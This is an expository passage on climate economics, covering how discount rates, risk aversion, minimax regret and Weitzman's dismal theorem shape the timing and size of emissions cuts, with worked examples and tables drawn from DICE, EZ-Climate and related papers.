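The discount rate can decide whether a single project is worthwhile, but it does not switch climate policy as a whole between waiting and acting, even with SCCs that range from $33 to $429. Suppose a project avoids emissions in 2020 at a cost of $100 a tonne. It passes a cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2 percent, where each tonne avoided is worth $170, but fails at 3 percent, where each tonne is worth $87.

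The $100-per-tonne project that is not worth doing in 2020 may be worth doing later, because the SCC rises as the world gets warmer and richer. At a 3 percent discount rate, the SCC reaches $103 for a tonne emitted in 2025, so the project is worth doing by then. At 4 percent, it is $60 in 2025 and $110 in 2050, so the project becomes worth doing sometime in the 2040s. At 5 percent, the carbon price on the best path is still only $92 in 2060. The discount rate can thus delay the project by more than forty years, but none of these rates rules it out permanently.

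A climate policy includes many projects, with costs from almost nothing to several hundred dollars a tonne. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent adds only the ones that cost between $87 and $170. In DICE, complete replacement of fossil fuels costs $515 for the last tonne avoided in 2050, and the last tonne at a control rate μ costs $515 × μ^1.6. Setting this equal to the SCC gives the best control rate:

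$$\mu = \left(\frac{\mathrm{SCC}}{515}\right)^{1/1.6}$$

Doubling the SCC raises the control rate by only about 54 percent, because each further cut is more expensive than the last. In the 5 percent run, the SCC for 2050 is $77 and the formula gives a control rate of 30 percent, which matches the table. In the 2 percent run, the SCC is $289 and the formula gives 70 percent, slightly above the model's 64 percent.

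The path changes gradually with the discount rate, but spending changes more than emissions do. In 2050, the control rate is 2.4 times as high at a 1 percent discount rate as at 5 percent, and the share of output spent on cuts is almost ten times as high. People who agree that the world should cut emissions could still disagree widely about how much to spend.

At every discount rate modeled, the control rate, or share of emissions avoided, starts low and keeps rising until it is at or near 100 percent or the century ends. Even at a 1 percent discount rate, the world avoids a quarter of its emissions in 2030 and nearly three-quarters in 2050. A lower discount rate makes the control rate rise faster, but in none of the runs do most of the emissions reductions come early.

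Missing the best path by a moderate amount may not cost much either. In the journal version of their paper, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that the best path is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, in present value. A path that holds warming to 2°C is worth $107 trillion more, although it avoids 55 percent of emissions in 2050, compared with 39 percent on the best path. The $12 trillion difference is about 0.2 percent of the present value of all future consumption. These figures use the main case's discount rate. A planner with a lower rate would rank the two paths differently, since the 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test at 2 percent.

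### Why the early years look alike

In the table, the control rate for 2030 is 24 percent at every discount rate from 1 to 4 percent because Barrage and Nordhaus limit how fast it can rise in every run. The match therefore doesn't show that the same first step is best at every discount rate. The limit is 12 percentage points in five years, a figure they took from detailed energy models run with extremely high carbon prices. The resulting ceiling seems to be 24 percent in 2030, 48 percent in 2040 and 72 percent in 2050. The run with a 1 percent discount rate is at the ceiling on all three dates, and the 2 percent run is there through 2040.

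In 2040 the 1 and 2 percent runs have the same carbon price, $176 a tonne. In the 1 percent run, a tonne emitted that year does over $500 of damage, so the planner would pay much more than $176 to avoid it if the ceiling allowed. The formula above, applied to 2030 with that year's higher replacement cost, suggests that without the ceiling the 4 percent run would still avoid about 25 percent of emissions, but the 1 percent run would avoid nearly 90 percent.

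Carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 are higher at a 1 percent discount rate (48 billion tonnes) than at 5 percent (43 billion tonnes). People who discount the future less save and invest more, which raises output and emissions, and the ceiling stops them from cutting the extra emissions.

A ceiling is a crude way to represent how hard it is to replace power stations and buildings quickly. They last for decades, and only so many workers know how to replace them. *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) models this difficulty directly. Its planner buys long-lasting equipment, such as insulation or clean power plants, that avoids emissions for years, whereas the planner in DICE chooses each year's cuts from a cost curve. Buying the equipment faster costs more per unit, so retrofitting every building in a country in three months would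 cost far more than doing it over three decades.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared this equipment model with a cost-curve model for the years 2007 to 2030. Both had the same limit on total emissions, the same discounted total cost and a discount rate of 4 percent. Their starting carbon prices were almost the same, at $17 a tonne in the cost-curve model and $18.60 in the equipment model. But in the first year, the planner in the cost-curve model spends $100 billion and avoids 12 billion tonnes, about 40 percent of world emissions, while the planner in the equipment model spends $300 billion and avoids less than 1 billion tonnes. Spending in the equipment model then declines, because a sector that is already clean only needs to replace worn-out equipment.

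Spending on equipment is concentrated early, while most of the emissions cuts come later. A low carbon price today is therefore weak evidence that spending should be low today. Equipment bought now avoids emissions and also reduces the need to rush later, so it can be worth buying even if it costs more per tonne than the current carbon price. In one example, spending $25 a tonne in industry is better than spending $15 a tonne in buildings, because industry is harder to clean up and needs more time.

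This result depends on equipment costing more when people buy it faster. If the speed of buying didn't affect the price, the best plan would be to wait for the right date and replace everything at once. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues offer their numbers as an illustration, not a climate policy recommendation. But both models use the same discount rate, so the threefold gap in first-year spending doesn't come from a difference in how they value the future.

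The cheapest way to meet an early emissions target can make a later one harder to meet. *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and the Optimal Timing of Mitigation Measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) discusses the European Union's plan to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2050. Using only the cheapest measures to reach the 2020 target could leave Europe with equipment that makes the 2050 target impossible to meet at an acceptable cost. It may be better to start early on some expensive measures that take a long time to carry out.

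### When the limit is already fixed

In cost-effectiveness analysis the planner puts no price on damage, but the discount rate still affects the timing. Suppose the world may emit a fixed total of carbon dioxide by 2100, and avoiding a tonne costs $100 this year. A planner who can earn 5 percent on investments could put the $100 aside and have $105 next year. If avoiding a tonne next year costs less than $105, it is cheaper to wait, and if it costs more, it is cheaper to act now. On the cheapest path neither change saves money, so the carbon price p has to rise at the discount rate r:

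$$p_t = p_0\,e^{rt}$$

With a higher discount rate, the carbon price starts lower and climbs faster. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) measures this effect in WITCH, a model with 13 world regions and a detailed energy system. With a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2100, lowering the rate in the model from 5 to 2 percent raises the starting price from $21 to $55 a tonne and reduces the 2100 price from $1,093 to $289.

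Most of the delay in cutting emissions at a 5 percent discount rate comes from exceeding the carbon budget and later removing the excess carbon dioxide from the air. In WITCH, the world can do this with machines or by burning crops for power and burying the gas. The amount removed after reaching net zero equals 46 percent of the budget at 5 percent and 16 percent at 2 percent, a difference of about 300 billion tonnes. Yet the lower rate moves the year of net-zero emissions from 2072 to 2079, because a world that cuts more at the start can finish more slowly, so a net-zero date alone is a poor measure of how early a plan cuts emissions.

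The discount rate also affects how the costs are divided between generations. Emmerling and colleagues compared costs as a share of income for people living in 2020–2050 and in 2080–2110. The later generation's burden is about four times the earlier one's at a discount rate of 5 percent, and roughly equal to it at 2 to 3 percent. Detailed energy models usually use 5 or 6 percent, so many published plans for meeting a temperature target leave most of the effort to later generations, though no one has openly argued for this. The costs also exclude damage from the extra warming while cumulative emissions exceed the carbon budget. That damage would fall on the same later generations.

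Removal technology makes overspending of the carbon budget more sensitive to the discount rate. Each extra percentage point on the rate adds 11.7 points to the share of the budget that the world overspends and later repays when both removal methods are available, but only 1.6 points when neither is. Part of this difference is true by definition, since a world that can't remove much carbon dioxide can't repay much. In that world, a higher rate still lowers the starting carbon price and delays some of the work, but the planner has to stay within the budget throughout. Someone planning against a permanent loss of control over AI is in a similar position.

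## Risk aversion and regret as reasons to cut emissions early

The planner in DICE maximises wellbeing for a single best guess about climate damage, and its plan depends heavily on the discount rate. Some economists have changed the planner's decision rule instead of the rate. In one version the planner is more averse to risk, and in another it chooses the policy that would be the smallest mistake in the worst case. Both versions favour early cuts, so people who disagree about how to value the future might still agree on acting early.

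### Separating risk from time

Suppose one worker earns $50,000 this year and will earn $150,000 next year, while another tosses a coin to decide which of those salaries to receive for life. Many people would mind the coin toss much more. Standard climate models can't represent this difference, because they use a single parameter, η, for both aversion to uneven consumption over time and aversion to risk.

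As a result, a standard planner who becomes more afraid of climate damage may spend less to prevent it. *Applying Asset Pricing Theory to Calibrate the Price of Climate Risk* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2016) assumes a risk aversion of 7. In a standard model, η would then also have to be 7. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, the ηg term alone would add 10.5 percentage points to the discount rate, and preventing $1,000 of flood damage a century from now would be worth about five cents today. Daniel and colleagues found that, under standard preferences, the carbon price falls towards zero as risk aversion rises.

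The gap between the returns on safe bonds and on shares, described earlier, is some evidence that the two attitudes differ. Bonds return little and shares return much more, which suggests that people need little reward for postponing consumption but a large one for bearing risk.

Epstein-Zin preferences, named after the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, give each attitude its own number. The planner's wellbeing from period t onwards is

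$$U_t = \Big[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\,\rho} + \beta\,\big(E_t[U_{t+1}^{\,\alpha}]\big)^{\rho/\alpha}\Big]^{1/\rho}$$

where c_t is consumption and β is 1/(1 + δ). The planner starts with the expectation E_t, which covers all the ways the future could go, and replaces them with one certain outcome that would be just as good. Risk aversion, which is 1 − α, determines how cautious this replacement is. With a risk aversion of 2, an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 is worth as much as a certain $75,000. With a risk aversion of 7, it is worth only about $56,000.

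The planner then weighs the certain outcome against consumption today. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which is 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. A planner with a high EIS doesn't much mind having less in one period and more in another.

When α equals ρ, the formula gives the same choices as the standard model, and risk aversion and 1/EIS both equal η. Otherwise 1/EIS roughly replaces η in the Ramsey rule, so a planner can fear a catastrophe more without discounting it more. Daniel and colleagues held the EIS at 0.9 and the interest rate at about 3.1 percent while raising risk aversion from a very low level to one that fits the historical gap between returns on shares and bonds. This raised the carbon price by around 50 percent.

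### A carbon price that starts high and falls

*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) describes EZ-Climate, the model behind this result. Its planner decides how much to cut emissions in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Between these dates, the planner receives news, equally likely to be good or bad, about the climate's fragility, meaning how much damage a given build-up of greenhouse gases will do. The possible histories form a tree, with one decision in 2015, two in 2030, four in 2060 and so on. By 2300 the planner knows the fragility exactly.

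In the model, warming causes gradual losses and may also trigger a tipping point, which permanently reduces consumption. The chance of hitting the tipping point within 30 years is (T/6)² for warming of T degrees, or 25 percent at 3°C and 100 percent at 6°C. Daniel and colleagues admit that the 6°C figure may be arbitrary.

In the base case, the carbon price starts above $100 a tonne in 2015, typically rises for a short time and then declines. One reason is that early cuts work as insurance. The planner in 2015 doesn't know how fragile the climate is, and bad news does more harm if it arrives when there is less time to respond. As the planner learns more, less uncertainty remains to insure against. Tipping points increase the insurance value of early cuts, because later cuts can't reverse the damage once the climate has crossed one.

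The price also falls because technology improves. When Daniel and colleagues removed technological progress, the price path became flatter. The cost of any given cut declines by 1.5 percent a year, and by up to 3 percent if the world has already cut a lot, so by 2100 the cost is between 8 and 28 percent of its 2015 level. This means the price can fall without cuts getting smaller. Once costs have halved, a price of $50 leads to the same cuts as $100 did before.

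Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, argue that the carbon price should rise over time. Their model also separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. It makes damage proportional to output, so economic growth pushes the carbon price up. When they made uncertainty fade over time, as the tree in EZ-Climate does, the price rose more slowly but still rose. It fell only after 2200, and only when they also let the world remove enough carbon dioxide to reverse all the warming since 1900. They doubt that people will steadily become more certain about climate damage.

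This dispute matters less for the timing of spending than the two titles suggest. Olijslagers and colleagues also want a significant carbon price now, and the model of long-lived equipment in the previous section showed that a rising price is compatible with heavy early spending.

Daniel and colleagues also estimated the cost of delay. They assumed no emissions cuts in the first period and calculated how much extra consumption people would then need to be as well off as on the best path. People would need 11 percent more each year for a five-year delay, 23 percent for ten years and 36 percent for fifteen. A longer delay increases both the yearly loss and the number of years it lasts, so the total grows roughly with the square of the delay. A one-year delay costs about $1 trillion, five years $24 trillion and ten years $100 trillion.

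These figures compare delay with a very fast start. In EZ-Climate, the cost of cutting emissions depends on the share avoided but not on how quickly they are cut. At $100 a tonne, the model's cost curve implies an immediate cut of about 62 percent, whereas DICE-2023 allows no more than 24 percent by 2030. Part of the estimated cost of delay therefore probably comes from comparing it with cuts that could not have been made that quickly.

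*Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) rebuilds the model with data from the IPCC's sixth assessment. Its planner doesn't know which of three damage functions is right or how severe the damage will be under each. With a discount rate of 2 percent or lower, the best plan keeps warming in 2100 below 2°C, even if cutting emissions costs more than the IPCC estimates.

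The result still depends on the discount rate. When Bauer and colleagues varied their assumptions, discounting was the main source of uncertainty about the carbon price in the near term, and the pace of technological progress was the main source in the distant future. Discounting remained the main source of uncertainty about temperature for much longer, because later spending can't undo the warming caused by early inaction unless the world removes carbon dioxide on a large scale or reflects sunlight away from the Earth.

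### Why the discount rate still matters

Wagner, a co-author of both models, had already questioned whether this approach could avoid the argument about discounting. In the tests mentioned earlier, Hogan and Wagner used the 2016 version of DICE to examine extreme warming and then Epstein-Zin preferences.

Nobody knows the exact climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so extreme warming is possible. Hogan and Wagner gave the sensitivity five possible values, including a 2 percent chance of about 16°C. This raised the 2015 carbon price only from $31 to $35. They then accounted for the longer time a more sensitive climate needs to reach its final temperature. In their version, the time grows with the square of the sensitivity, so the 16°C case takes about 27 times as long as DICE's usual 3.1°C. Even in that case, warming stays below 4.5°C for the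 first century. The carbon price fell to $29, slightly less than with no uncertainty, because the worst damage came so late that discounting removed most of its present value.

Hogan and Wagner next varied risk aversion and the EIS separately. The table gives the carbon price for 2015, in 2010 dollars, with DICE's usual timing of warming and with the slower timing.

| EIS | Timing of warming | Risk aversion 1.45 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 4 | Risk aversion 6 |
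|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | Usual | $30 | $31 | $31 | $33 |
| 0.69 | Slower | $26 | $26 | $26 | $26 |
| 1.5 | Usual | $137 | $138 | $143 | $148 |
| 1.5 | Slower | $114 | $114 | $115 | $115 |

Raising risk aversion from 1.45 to 6 adds at most $11 to the carbon price, while raising the EIS from 0.69 to 1.5 more than quadruples it. With the δ of 1.5 percent used in this version of DICE and growth of 2 percent, the simple Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 4.4 percent at the lower EIS and 2.8 percent at the higher one, so choosing a high EIS largely amounts to choosing a low discount rate.

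Evidence on the EIS doesn't settle the matter. Early studies of households found values close to zero, but many climate models with Epstein-Zin preferences use 1.5 or more, following research on financial markets. One of the papers presenting these models cites Pindyck and Wang in support of its EIS, but Hogan and Wagner point out that Pindyck and Wang combined 1.5 with a δ of almost 5 percent, which would mean a discount rate of over 6 percent if growth were 2 percent. Epstein himself, writing with Farhi and Strzalecki, has also noted that preferences fitted to financial markets imply that people would pay a puzzlingly large amount to learn about future risks early.

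Hogan and Wagner are right that the carbon price still depends on discounting. Daniel and colleagues also found that the EIS and δ were among the most important inputs to EZ-Climate. But risk aversion has a small effect in Hogan and Wagner's tests partly because their planner is unsure only about climate sensitivity. In EZ-Climate, the planner also faces permanent losses from tipping points, and risk aversion raises the price by about half at an unchanged interest rate. Risk aversion can therefore be an extra reason to cut emissions early at a given discount rate, though a smaller one than a lower rate. The argument about timing depends on the climate changing slowly, and would have little force for a catastrophe that could happen within a few years.

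### Choosing the smallest worst regret

Minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best policy for that world. The planner finds each policy's largest regret across all possible worlds and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

In this made-up example, each cost is spending on emission cuts plus losses from climate damage, in trillions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

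| Policy | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 25 (0) | 65 (15) | 205 (115) | 98 | 115 |
| Medium cuts | 30 (5) | 50 (0) | 110 (20) | 63 | 20 |
| Fast cuts | 40 (15) | 65 (15) | 90 (0) | 65 | 15 |

If damage turns out to be severe, fast cuts have the lowest cost, at 90. Slow cuts cost 205, so their regret is 115. A planner who considers the three worlds equally likely chooses medium cuts, which have the lowest average cost. A planner who follows minimax regret chooses fast cuts, because their regret is at most 15.

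Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied the rule to 100 model structures. These combined five economic and population scenarios, two climate models, five damage functions and two dates from which the world can remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. They calculated the best policy for each structure and tested each policy in all 100 structures.

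The minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret, reaches net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. Peak warming under this policy averages 2.2°C across the structures and reaches 2.6°C in the hottest. About 80 percent of the candidate policies reach net zero after 2050, and 30 percent after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the best average result when every structure is equally likely. It reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy.

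They found that emitting too much causes much more regret than emitting too little. When a policy emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than would have been best, the average regret is about four times as high as when it emits that much less. The largest regret is about fifteen times as high. (This amount of carbon is equivalent to about 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly forty years of emissions at the current rate.)

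The highest regrets come from model structures in which warming slows economic growth. Slower growth in one year lowers output in every later year. If growth falls from 2 to 1.9 percent a year, output is about 9 percent lower after a century.

The choice of rule seems to matter less for the next few years than for the decades after. Most of the candidate policies cut emissions rapidly until 2030 and diverge only after that. Rennels and colleagues cap the fall in emissions from one year to the next at 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and this limit, like the one in DICE-2023, may explain some of the early agreement. Their planner also sets the whole path at the start and never revises it, whereas in EZ-Climate the prospect of learning more helps explain why the price starts high and then falls.

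### Discounting and the worst case on the list

Rennels and colleagues used a δ of 0.5 percent and an η of 1 for their main results, then repeated the analysis with DICE-2023's values of 1 percent and 1.5. With growth of 2 percent, these give discount rates of 2.5 and 4 percent. Most policies became less strict at the higher rate, but the one chosen by minimax regret was still strict, and emitting too much still caused more regret than emitting too little.

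They did not test a lower rate, which would probably have strengthened the result, or one as high as Weitzman's 6 percent. They expect a high enough rate would reduce the difference between the two kinds of regret. The case for fast cuts therefore holds at two quite different discount rates, but it may not hold at every rate economists have defended.

Another approach treats the discount rate as one of the uncertainties, as DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad did in an earlier minimax-regret analysis that supported a rate of 2 percent. A planner who does this needs a common scale for regret, because otherwise the people with the lowest discount rate would have the largest regrets and the most influence on the choice.

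The standard objection to minimax regret is that the worst case on the list determines the choice, however unlikely it is. In the example above, the rule selects fast cuts whether severe damage has a 50 percent chance or a one-in-a-million chance. Without the severe column, the largest regrets are 15 for slow cuts, 5 for medium cuts and 15 for fast cuts, so the rule selects medium cuts.

Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to worst cases, and their list has some weak points. The damage function that slows growth, from a 2015 paper by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, gives implausible results over long periods. Without a limit, it implies that warming would eventually make cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer. Rennels and colleagues capped these gains at 500 percent of output, and losses cannot exceed 100 percent. A planner who distrusts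 this damage function has reason to doubt the 2050 date too.

The 100 structures also vary less in the cost of cutting emissions. Both versions of the cost model come from DICE-2016 and differ only in when large-scale carbon removal becomes possible. Rennels and colleagues vary the costs within each structure but average the results before calculating regret, so none of the structures represents a world in which cuts prove unusually expensive. Fast cuts would cause much more regret in such a world, so leaving it out may exaggerate the difference in regret between emitting too much and too little.

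To check that their result did not depend only on worst cases, Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the smallest average regret. It too stops emissions in 2050. However, choosing the smallest average regret is the same as choosing the best average result, because a policy's regret in each world is its shortfall from the best achievable result there, which is the same for every policy. In the example above, average cost and average regret are both $1.7 trillion lower with medium cuts than with fast cuts.

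The policy with the smallest average regret should therefore match the one from averaging the models, but their dates for stopping emissions are nearly thirty years apart, possibly because the averaging planner could choose any path, while the regret rules were applied only to the 100 candidates. Among those candidates, the policy with the best average result and the one with the smallest worst-case regret stop emissions on the same date. The gap is therefore poor evidence of how much regret aversion speeds up cuts.

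A longer list of possible worlds wouldn't necessarily make minimax regret more reliable. If a planner added one world in which slow cuts led to human extinction, the regret in that world could be larger than in any other, even if that world were extremely unlikely.

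## Cost-benefit analysis of rare and very large losses

Under minimax regret, one far-fetched disaster can determine a planner's decision, because the rule ignores probabilities. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some risks such disasters also dominate cost-benefit analysis, even though it weights each outcome by its probability. He called this result the dismal theorem. If he is right, the worst outcomes matter more to the planner's decision than the discount rate does.

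### The dismal theorem

A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is less than one in a million under the thin-tailed curve and 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed curve. Past observations help little in choosing between the curves because they contain almost no extreme cases.

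The 2009 model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Weitzman calculates how much people would give up today so that people in the future have one more dollar for certain. If consumption is 1 today and c in T years' time, the answer is

$$M = \frac{E\left[c^{-\eta}\right]}{(1+\delta)^T}$$

The top line is expected marginal utility, the value of an extra dollar averaged over all possible futures. Futures in which people are very poor raise it greatly.

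Suppose the logarithm of c is normally distributed with mean zero and a known standard deviation s. Expected marginal utility is then e to the power η²s²/2. With η at 2, that is 1.6 when s is 0.5 and about 66 million when s is 3. If a planner is 99 percent sure that s is 0.5 but allows a 1 percent chance that it is 3, expected marginal utility is over 600,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent chance.

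In the theorem, the planner has no firm upper limit for s and must estimate it from a finite number of observations. Weitzman shows that the probability of very large values of s then falls only as a power of s (for example, as 1/s¹⁰), while the corresponding marginal utility rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite. More observations raise the power, but the average stays infinite for any finite number of them. The result also requires that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that the value of an extra dollar then rises without limit.

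Pure time preference affects only the denominator of the formula. Over 200 years, the denominator is 1.2 at Stern's δ of 0.1 percent and about 370 at Nordhaus's 3 percent. An infinite numerator divided by either number is still infinite, so choosing between the two values of δ no longer changes the result.

### A floor on consumption

Nobody would give up everything to deliver one dollar to the future. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. This makes the amount people would give up finite, but the amount then depends on where he sets the minimum.

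Suppose η is 2, ignoring growth and pure time preference, and future consumption has a 99.9 percent chance of being normal and a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing to 1 percent of normal. An extra dollar is worth 1/0.01², or 10,000, times as much after the collapse as in normal times. Multiplied by the 0.1 percent chance, this adds 10 to an expected marginal utility that would otherwise be about 1. If consumption can instead fall to 0.1 percent of normal, the extra dollar is worth a million times as much, and the same 0.1 percent chance adds 1,000, a hundred times more than before.

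If consumption can't fall below some floor, the worst outcome doesn't always contribute the most to expected marginal utility. If marginal utility is 1 at normal consumption and varies with the inverse square of consumption, a 5 percent chance that consumption falls to a twentieth of normal adds 20. A 0.1 percent chance that it falls to 1 percent of normal adds only 10.

Weitzman links the floor to the value of a statistical life (VSL). With η at 2, a VSL of 100 times yearly consumption implies a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption, and a VSL of 1,000 times implies about 0.1 percent. He takes the lower VSL from studies of individual risks, but thinks the value of civilisation per person may be much higher. To remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption if the VSL is 100 times yearly consumption, and 83 percent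 if it is 1,000 times.

Discounting matters again once there is a floor. In the example above, lowering the floor from 1 to 0.1 percent of normal makes the future dollar about 90 times as valuable, while lowering δ from 3 to 0.1 percent over a 200-year horizon makes it about 300 times as valuable. Weitzman's claim that discounting is secondary therefore holds only when there is no floor or a very low one.

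### The first dollar and the whole budget

*Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (Horowitz and Lange, 2014) shows that where Weitzman's formula applies, the best amount to spend on protection is finite, so an infinite value for the first dollar doesn't mean that people should spend everything. Once the planner has set something aside for the future, even people living after a collapse have more than the floor, so the next dollar is worth less to them.

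The table continues the example with a 0.1 percent chance of collapse. It assumes that every dollar set aside today reaches the future in full, whatever happens.

| Consumption after a collapse | Added to expected marginal utility | Best share of today's consumption to set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of normal | 10 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% of normal | 1,000 | 6.2% |
| 0.01% of normal | 100,000 | 6.3% |
| Zero | Infinite | 6.3% |

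The floor has an enormous effect on the value of the first dollar but hardly any on the best plan.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts this argument but doubts that anyone can send consumption to the future with certainty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe remains possible under many policies. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't guarantee that people will have anything to live on if it happens.

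In Millner's version, the probability of warming of T degrees falls as 1/T^g at high temperatures, and consumption falls as 1/T^γ. The benefit of further cuts is finite only if

$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

One published distribution of climate sensitivity has a g of 2, and damages in DICE imply a γ of 2. With these values, the condition requires η to be below 1.5, but the version of DICE that Weitzman and Nordhaus were debating used 2. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman proposed, η must be below 1.15. If deeper cuts make the tail thinner, the planner should cut at least far enough to satisfy the condition. If no cut can do so, the model's optimal policy is to give up all of today's consumption, which nobody would accept.

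Millner concludes that the problem comes from the usual utility function, which makes the loss unlimited as consumption approaches zero. With other plausible functions, the total is finite and depends much less on the tail. Choosing one for a whole society is still difficult. Millner shows that adding up individual preferences can produce an unlimited social loss even if each person would pay only a limited amount to avoid a catastrophe. A tiny, very risk-averse minority can then dominate the total, much as a few people's preferences dominated the average carbon price in the survey data that Dong, Tol and Wang used.

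### Is the tail that fat?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He expanded the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The usual utility function implies that people should pay even if the chance of a strike is one in a hundred billion billion, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

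Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Declines of more than 50 percent in output per person occurred in 1.1 percent of country-years, mostly because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. Suppose the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its earlier level is proportional to c^k. Nordhaus estimates k at 4.2 for all the disasters in his sample and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. Using a k of roughly 3, he concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show.

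The margin is smaller than this suggests. Nordhaus estimated k from the cumulative probability, so η has to be below k. His test allows η to be as high as k + 1, which would be correct if k described the probability density. For the worst declines, an η of 2 passes only narrowly, and the standard error on k is 0.75. The countries in the sample also had neighbours that could trade with them, send aid or take in refugees. A worldwide collapse would leave no such help, so it could be worse than anything in these data.

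Nordhaus also argues that ice-core records put climate sensitivity below about 12°C, which would exclude the extreme tail of the distribution. But a limit on temperature limits losses only if the planner knows how much damage that temperature would do. In the version of DICE that Weitzman examined, 10°C of warming lowers output by only 19 percent. After two centuries of 2 percent growth, people would still be 44 times as rich as today, compared with 55 times without warming. This damage function largely rules out catastrophe by assumption, though Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant it for such high temperatures.

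Weitzman's main response is that infinity is "a side show". Anyone can remove it with a floor, a different utility function or a maximum temperature, but the finite answer may still depend on details that nobody can check. He thinks economists should therefore be less confident and study extreme outcomes more closely. He also sees this as a reason for deeper emissions cuts, though he can't say how much deeper. If one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is essential and another, equally credible, says it is unnecessary, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because being uninsured in a fire is much worse than paying for unneeded insurance.

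The theorem therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending, but it gives planners a reason to test whether a recommendation changes with the floor. In the table, the best budget barely changes, but in Weitzman's example of a life-ending catastrophe, the most people would pay rises from 33 to 83 percent of consumption.

### Every catastrophe at once

Nordhaus objected that people who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety", because so many conceivable disasters have infinitely bad outcomes. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that only about half a dozen are serious candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He said that each may deserve its own rough estimate of probabilities and policies, and that the other risks are no reason to ignore climate change.

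Weitzman ranks possible catastrophes by their probability. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a very large asteroid strike is extremely unlikely, whereas he guesses that there is a 1 percent chance of warming of more than 20°C. The comparison is sensible, but it requires the losses to be finite. If both were infinite, a one-in-a-million chance would be as bad as a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

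When losses are finite, planners still have to decide how many catastrophes to prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show that planners can make the wrong choices if they judge large projects one at a time, even if they estimate every cost and benefit correctly.

In their example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. With η at 2 and no discounting, total wellbeing is −1/c now plus −1/c later, where c is consumption at each date.

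| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If people faced only one catastrophe, they would give up at most 33 percent of their consumption to prevent it. The threat of a second catastrophe makes the future poorer and raises this to 40 percent. A project that prevents either one for 35 percent of consumption therefore seems worthwhile when the planner assesses it alone. But people would give up only 60 percent to prevent both catastrophes. After paying for one project, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption for the other, which is less than it costs, so the best plan is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

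Preventing the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes, in which the benefit of preventing one is far above the cost and the benefits of preventing the other two are only moderately above theirs. A planner who could carry out just one project should choose the one with the largest benefit, but the best plan overall is to carry out only the other two. A chart in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* shows how Martin and Pindyck's selection from seven risks, including pandemics, climate change and nuclear terrorism, changes with people's risk aversion and time preference.

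These conflicts arise because the projects cost a large share of income. In the two-catastrophe example, preventing both is best whenever each project costs less than a third of consumption. If each cost 1 percent of consumption, the ordinary test would give the right answer, even though the catastrophes would be just as severe.

### When nobody survives

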